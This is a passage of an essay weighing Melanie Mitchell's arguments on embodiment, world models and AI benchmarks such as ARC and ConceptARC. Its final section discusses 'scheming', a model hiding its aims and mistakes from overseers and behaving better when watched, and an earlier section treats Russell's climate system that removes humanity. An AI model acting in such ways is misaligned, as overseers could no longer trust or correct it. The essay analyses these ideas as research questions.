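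Part of the trouble is that philosophers use "embodiment" in a "deceptively diverse" range of senses, as Wolfendale warns in an interview in The Philosopher. For example, having a body is different from having learned through one. Hawking had normal use of his body until he was a young man, and a brain in a vat may once have had a body too. These examples show that intelligence can survive the loss of a body or most of its use, but a body might still be necessary to acquire it.

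The alien is a better example if it never had a body, but then the example assumes the point in dispute. We might well call such a being intelligent if it gave good answers over the radio. Mitchell doubts whether anything could learn to give them without ever having had a body. LLMs are a more useful example than the alien because they exist.

Conner's version of the requirement may not exclude LLMs anyway. When a model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects its mistake, it is adapting to feedback, even though its environment is software. Mitchell contrasts humans, who actively seek information, with "passive predictors of next tokens." The phrase describes an LLM well during its initial training, but not a system that learns by trial and error or works as an agent.

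### Learning about the world from words

In a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review, Ilya Sutskever said that a network trained to predict the next word accurately is "learning a world model," which would explain how text could be enough. The reasoning is that text describes the world, so modeling what it describes helps predict the next word. Suppose a child in a story knocks a full glass off a table. The next sentence will probably mention a spill or broken glass. A network could learn that from the words that usually follow, but such accidents vary so much from story to story that a rough model of glasses, liquids and falling would cover far more of them than any list of phrases.

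Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning took the opposite view in 2022, writing that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence," however long the training lasts. Current LLMs don't directly test this claim, because many of them also learn from images and through trial and error, and if such a model shows common sense, it may not have come from text.

The two sides also expect different things of a world model. Chen and colleagues, as quoted by another Daily Nous commenter, require only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. An LLM that correctly says what would have happened to the glass on a carpet has, to that extent, a world model. Mitchell accepts that language captures "an enormous amount of information" about the physical and social worlds, but she thinks LLMs' strange errors show that any world models they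 have "are not like ours." Both could be right, because a model of the world can be good enough to answer such questions and still work quite differently from a person's.

One of her examples is a test by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Subtracting them gives 185. In 2025, the researchers found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals.

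This looks like a failure to use common sense, since a model that makes this mistake would presumably give the right answer if asked directly whether small kiwis count. However, Mitchell gives no scores for people, who can also be misled by a detail because they assume it is there for a reason, and the models tested are older than those of late 2026.

LLMs are also weak at spatial reasoning, which is perhaps closer to what one learns by having a body. On Daily Nous, David Duffy quotes research that attributes this weakness to their mainly text-based design. Writing out their reasoning step by step helps the models a lot with mathematics, but it brought only "limited gains" on spatial tasks. Duffy notes that spatial reasoning is "core business" for animals and for infants who cannot yet talk. He suspects that the weakness is temporary, like chatbots' early trouble with arithmetic, because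 developers are already building models that take in images as well as text. If he is right, a machine may need more than words to reason about space, but it might get what it needs from cameras, without a body.

### Superintelligence without common sense

In 2021 Mitchell also used the embodiment argument against warnings about superintelligent AI. The paperclip machine comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal." Stuart Russell imagines a climate-control system that decides to restore carbon dioxide levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent machine could have so little common sense. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can be separated from emotions and culture.

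But knowing what people want is different from wanting it. Russell's machine could understand that removing people would horrify its operators, and do it anyway because its objective covers only carbon dioxide. His wording leaves room for Mitchell's objection, since he writes that the system "believes the solution is" to remove people, which sounds like a misunderstanding. He then writes about inserting "the wrong objective," which makes it clearer that the danger lies in what the machine pursues. Mitchell might answer that a humanlike understanding of people brings some concern for them with it. That may often be true of humans, but she would need a further argument to show that it is true of machines.

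### What Mitchell thinks now

In March 2026 Mitchell told Riley that she was agnostic about the need for a body. In June, in The Yale Review, she gave several reasons why training on language alone won't suffice. The ones she called "perhaps most important" were that "we are embodied creatures," that we have a sense of self and of others, and that we care about the consequences of what we do.

The two statements are consistent if the June essay is about humanlike intelligence. Someone can be unsure whether every intelligence needs a body and still think that a machine without one will not come to think as we do. The essay supports this reading, because in it Mitchell infers from LLMs' errors that their world models differ from ours, and she accepts that LLMs can replace human intelligence in some domains. If she meant that language training cannot produce human-level ability, that claim would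 conflict with her uncertainty about whether intelligence needs a body. In either case, the errors do not show that the lack of a body causes them, since Waymo's cars also make strange errors even though they have sensors and move through the physical world.

She also told Riley that humans owe their generality more to their "social embedding" than to their individual intelligence. Nordell (2025) had already interviewed her about how social and cultural life makes people intelligent, in *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*. Her view could help the case for LLMs, because people have written down much of what they have learned from one another. A model trained on that writing gets some of the benefits of a society without having lived in one.

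Her claim that a body makes learning more efficient is more modest than the fourth fallacy. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. By the same reasoning, an LLM's need for far more examples than a child should not matter if it eventually reaches the same level. This argument works less well for common sense than for chess, where a program can play as many practice games as it needs. People need common sense most in new situations, where there are few examples to learn from. Waymo's cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles before November 2026, but three of them still drove into a closed stretch of highway.

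## Do high benchmark scores show abstraction and understanding?

Researchers mostly judge LLMs by benchmarks, whose questions are written in advance, whereas Waymo's cars have to handle whatever is on the road. Mitchell's third fallacy includes assuming that a high score on a benchmark shows the ability it is named after. One of the benchmarks she criticized in 2021 was the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Today's names suggest just as much ability. Companies sell "reasoning" models, and the best-known test of abstract thinking is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose successive versions also have "AGI" in their names.

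In The Yale Review, Mitchell gives four reasons why a score can exaggerate what a system can do. The first is contamination, where the questions, or very similar ones, were in the training data. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Second, a score doesn't show whether the system would still answer correctly after a small change to the question, such as the irrelevant detail, added by Apple's researchers, that some kiwis were smaller than average. Third, a system can get right answers for the wrong reasons. One neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Fourth, people who write tests for humans, such as the bar exam, assume that the candidate has not memorized a large part of the internet.

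### Clever Hans and the letter strings

In a December 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, Mitchell argued that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Her write-up, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes Clever Hans, a German horse who tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. Investigators declared his abilities genuine in 1904, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

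Mitchell discussed the horse again in an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, where she also set out her six principles for testing machines. She said researchers should watch for their own habit of seeing human traits in other things, look for other explanations of a success and run experiments to rule them out, and vary the questions. They should also be curious about how the system gets its answers, distinguish performance from competence, and study errors as closely as successes.

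Some of AI's results pass Pfungst's test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem. No questioner knew the proof, and it could not have been in the training data. Mitchell's objections are much stronger against tests whose answers people already know.

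Performance (the observed score) can also fall short of competence (the underlying ability). Babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they do not know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists think babies do know this but forget to search or cannot yet coordinate the movements.

A dispute about analogies concerned the same distinction. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat people on three of four analogy benchmarks and came close on the fourth. One benchmark uses strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, the natural answer for pqrs is pqrt. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, or replaced its letters with symbols such as % and &, and gave both people and GPT models the new order. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially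 worse.

Webb and his colleagues replied that the new problems also require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which LLMs were bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved such problems about as well as people. This is a good answer to the charge that the model had no grasp of the analogy, but a weaker one on robustness, because people handled the shuffled alphabet without code. Today's models often run code as they work, though, so this handicap matters less than it did.

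Such exchanges can take years. In 2007 researchers reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only in the helpful scene, and found that infants chose whichever puppet appeared in the scene with bouncing. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell admires this process and complains that people dismiss negative results about AI because AI improves so fast. But infants in 2024 were much like infants in 2007, whereas language models change so quickly that a finding about GPT-3 may have little bearing on the models people now use.

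### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, the scaling skeptic from the earlier debate, published the ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Chollet based the puzzles on core knowledge of things like objects, small numbers and simple geometry, which Mitchell counts as part of common sense.

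In one very easy puzzle of this kind, the first grid is a row of colored cells and the second is a single cell with the color from the middle of the row. People see the colors, but a model usually gets the grid as text, with a digit for each color, such as 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green. If the row is blue, red, green, the model gets 1 2 3, and the answer is 2. "Take the middle one" fits this example, but so does "take the second-smallest number." If the next row is green, blue, red, which is 3 1 2 as text, the first rule gives blue and the second gives red.

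Beger, Yi and colleagues found in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 4 proposed a rule close to the second one for a real puzzle of this kind. The rule happened to produce the correct grid, so an ordinary ARC evaluation would have counted the answer as correct.

For years ARC was very hard for AI. A 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85 percent on 100 hidden puzzles, and the best entry reached about 54 percent. Soon afterwards a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent on a different set of 100, and 88 percent with more computing time. People averaged 64 percent on a somewhat easier set. Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough," though it cost an estimated $5,000 per puzzle.

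Systems now also score highly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same type. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25 percent on the hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner, and that three other teams also passed 85 percent. Expense is no longer much of an objection either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. It runs an open model without internet access, and its agents write small programs, test them on the examples and revise the results.

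ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first, despite its success in mathematics. Its score tripled after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense long histories.

Its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only its own notes between moves, and 99.9 percent when it could also keep its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with its reasoning kept and 70.3 percent on the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent.

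The standard set-up is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but it probably underestimates what they can learn, because they lose most of their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. That is strong evidence that LLMs can learn some unfamiliar things quickly, at least in small worlds with consistent rules.

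### Right grids, wrong rules

Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, tested whether models solve such puzzles using the concepts the designers intended. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 tasks in ConceptARC, each of which tests one simple concept, such as "inside and outside." They asked the models for the rule as well as the grid, then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the examples, or wrong.

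When the tasks were given as text, o3 produced 77 percent of the grids correctly, compared with 73 percent for people. With programming tools it scored 76 percent, but about 27 percent of those correct answers came with unintended or wrong rules, compared with about 7 percent of people's correct answers. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number representing their color, and remove the first two.

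A model's stated rule might not be how it reached its answer, but the rules matched the grids in over 90 percent of the cases the team examined. The comparison with people is less certain. People saw pictures, so they could not have been misled by patterns in the digits. The team also could not classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were shortcuts, which is very unlikely, people's shortcut rate would have been 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. The models date from 2025, and the team did not test them at their highest effort.

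The models' rules also varied between runs. When the team ran a sample of 48 tasks three times, a model's rule stayed in the same category across all three runs for only a little over half of the tasks. The result is therefore good evidence that these models often used shortcuts, but not that they lacked the intended concept whenever they used one.

The scores alone overstated the models' abstraction on text but understated it on images. Given images, o3 with tools got only 29 percent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the tasks. Gemini got 6 percent of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 24 percent of the tasks. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the right rule and still produce the wrong grid.

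### One rule, five uses

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, went further by testing what else a model can do with a rule. They took 400 of the original ARC puzzles and gave models five jobs for each:

- write a program that applies the rule
- say which of five pairs of grids follow it
- make a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting one

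GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the usual output grid for 84 to 89 percent of the puzzles, but passed all five of the other tests on only 38 to 58 percent.

Some of that drop comes from requiring a pass on all five tests. GPT-5.4 passed the individual tests 74 to 85 percent of the time. If its failures had been unrelated, it would have passed all five on 34 percent of the puzzles, but it passed all five on 47 percent. Even someone who passed each test 90 percent of the time would pass all five on only 59 percent of the puzzles if their failures were unrelated.

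Beger and colleagues put more weight on inconsistency. When a model had written a correct program for a rule, most of its mistakes on other tests contradicted that program. But this is almost bound to happen, because a correct program disagrees with nearly every wrong answer. The frequency of the mistakes matters more. By Beger and colleagues' counts, when the five tested models had written a correct program, they misjudged about 7 percent of the pairs, failed to work backward in 10 percent of cases and failed to make a valid new example in 16 percent. The models also did each task in a fresh session, so they could not look back at the program. These results look more like unreliable use of a rule than ignorance of it.

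The five models did much worse on 50 new puzzles, scoring 17 to 64 percent on the usual output grids and passing all five tests on only 1 to 8 percent of the puzzles. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, since developers have reportedly trained some models on the old puzzles, but the new ones may also be harder. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it, and never measured how often people pass all five tests. It also ran the models mostly at low effort. Removing Claude's thinking budget lowered its score on the old puzzles from 38 to 22 percent, so more effort might well have raised the other scores.

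In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), a wider group that included Beger and Yi, looked for abstraction inside the models. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to models with public parameters. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. That is unreliable, but if its errors were random, it would have solved all ten in only about 1 percent of the puzzles. It seems to have found a rule and applied it consistently on many of them.

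The group then recorded the model's internal activity just after it had read the examples, and compared this activity across puzzles. In 73 percent of comparisons, the model represented a puzzle more like one that needed the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, than like one that needed a different operation. Chance would give 50 percent. The result barely changed when the group matched the puzzles for visual similarity.

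Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models form stable abstractions of these operations. The clusters followed the operations more closely than the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside," so the models may be abstracting something real but different from the concepts the test was named for. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that the models use these representations to produce their answers. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that models detect only superficial patterns.

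### Does an unhumanlike route matter?

We can tell that the rule about the second-smallest number is poor without asking how people think, because it fails when the colors change places. GPT-6 Astra's approach to ARC-AGI-3 was also strange. ARC Prize says it turned the games into logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Few people play like that, but the method worked on level after level. An unhumanlike method is evidence against understanding if it fails when the situation changes, and Astra's mostly did not.

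Another difficulty with counting unintended rules is that a few examples usually fit more than one rule, and the "intended" rule is the one people find natural. Beger and colleagues accept this and do not call the unintended rules incorrect. They argue that models need to share our concepts to generalize as we expect and explain themselves to us. That is a good reason to want humanlike abstraction, but it does not show that a model without such abstraction understands nothing.

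In 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer cited a survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. They also suggested that LLMs might have a different form of understanding from ours. On that view, Mitchell's experiments help show what the models understand and where their understanding fails. The experiments no longer support the flat denial in her 2021 paper that machines understand, though they still support its qualified claim that machines do not understand "in the human sense."

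Chen and colleagues' complaint about hypotheses that retreat after each success partly applies to ARC. Chollet presented the first version as a measure of "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence." Models passed it, then ARC-AGI-2, and have nearly finished ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, should arrive in early 2027. ARC Prize defends the series as a way to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. That is a reasonable research program, but each new version makes it harder to believe that the earlier ones measured what their name implied.

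The complaint applies less to PotARCin because it uses the original puzzles and tests whether a model has learned their rules. Mitchell said at NeurIPS that the field needs "more rigorous evaluation methods" rather than harder benchmarks, and PotARCin is an example. But it has no human score, so we don't know how much inconsistency is normal. If people also failed one of the five tests on half the puzzles, the models' results would look quite humanlike.

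### "Scheming" and other words

The third fallacy also covers words used for AI outside benchmarks. In The Yale Review, Mitchell calls the term "artificial intelligence" the field's "original sin" because it encourages people to see a program as an individual mind. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had preferred "complex information processing." Mitchell prefers to compare LLMs to libraries, markets and other technologies that give people access to what a society knows. She worries that people who talk of agents going "rogue" are assuming a humanlike drive for power. The same worry applies to "scheming," safety researchers' term for a model that hides its aims from its overseers.

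The usual reply is that words like "scheming" can be useful even if nobody knows what, if anything, is going on in the machine's mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the best way to predict a chess computer's next move is often to assume that it wants to win. Similarly, if we assume that a model is scheming, we would expect it to behave well when it appears to be watched and worse when it doesn't, which researchers can test. If they find that pattern, calling it "complex information processing" would be safer but less informative.

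McDermott's advice is still a good check on this. Researchers could call the behavior "G0034," list what they expect the model to do, and see which expectations they have evidence for. Evidence that a model hides its mistakes from its overseers would justify expecting it to hide more of them, but not, by itself, expecting the ambition or resentment that often goes with scheming in people.
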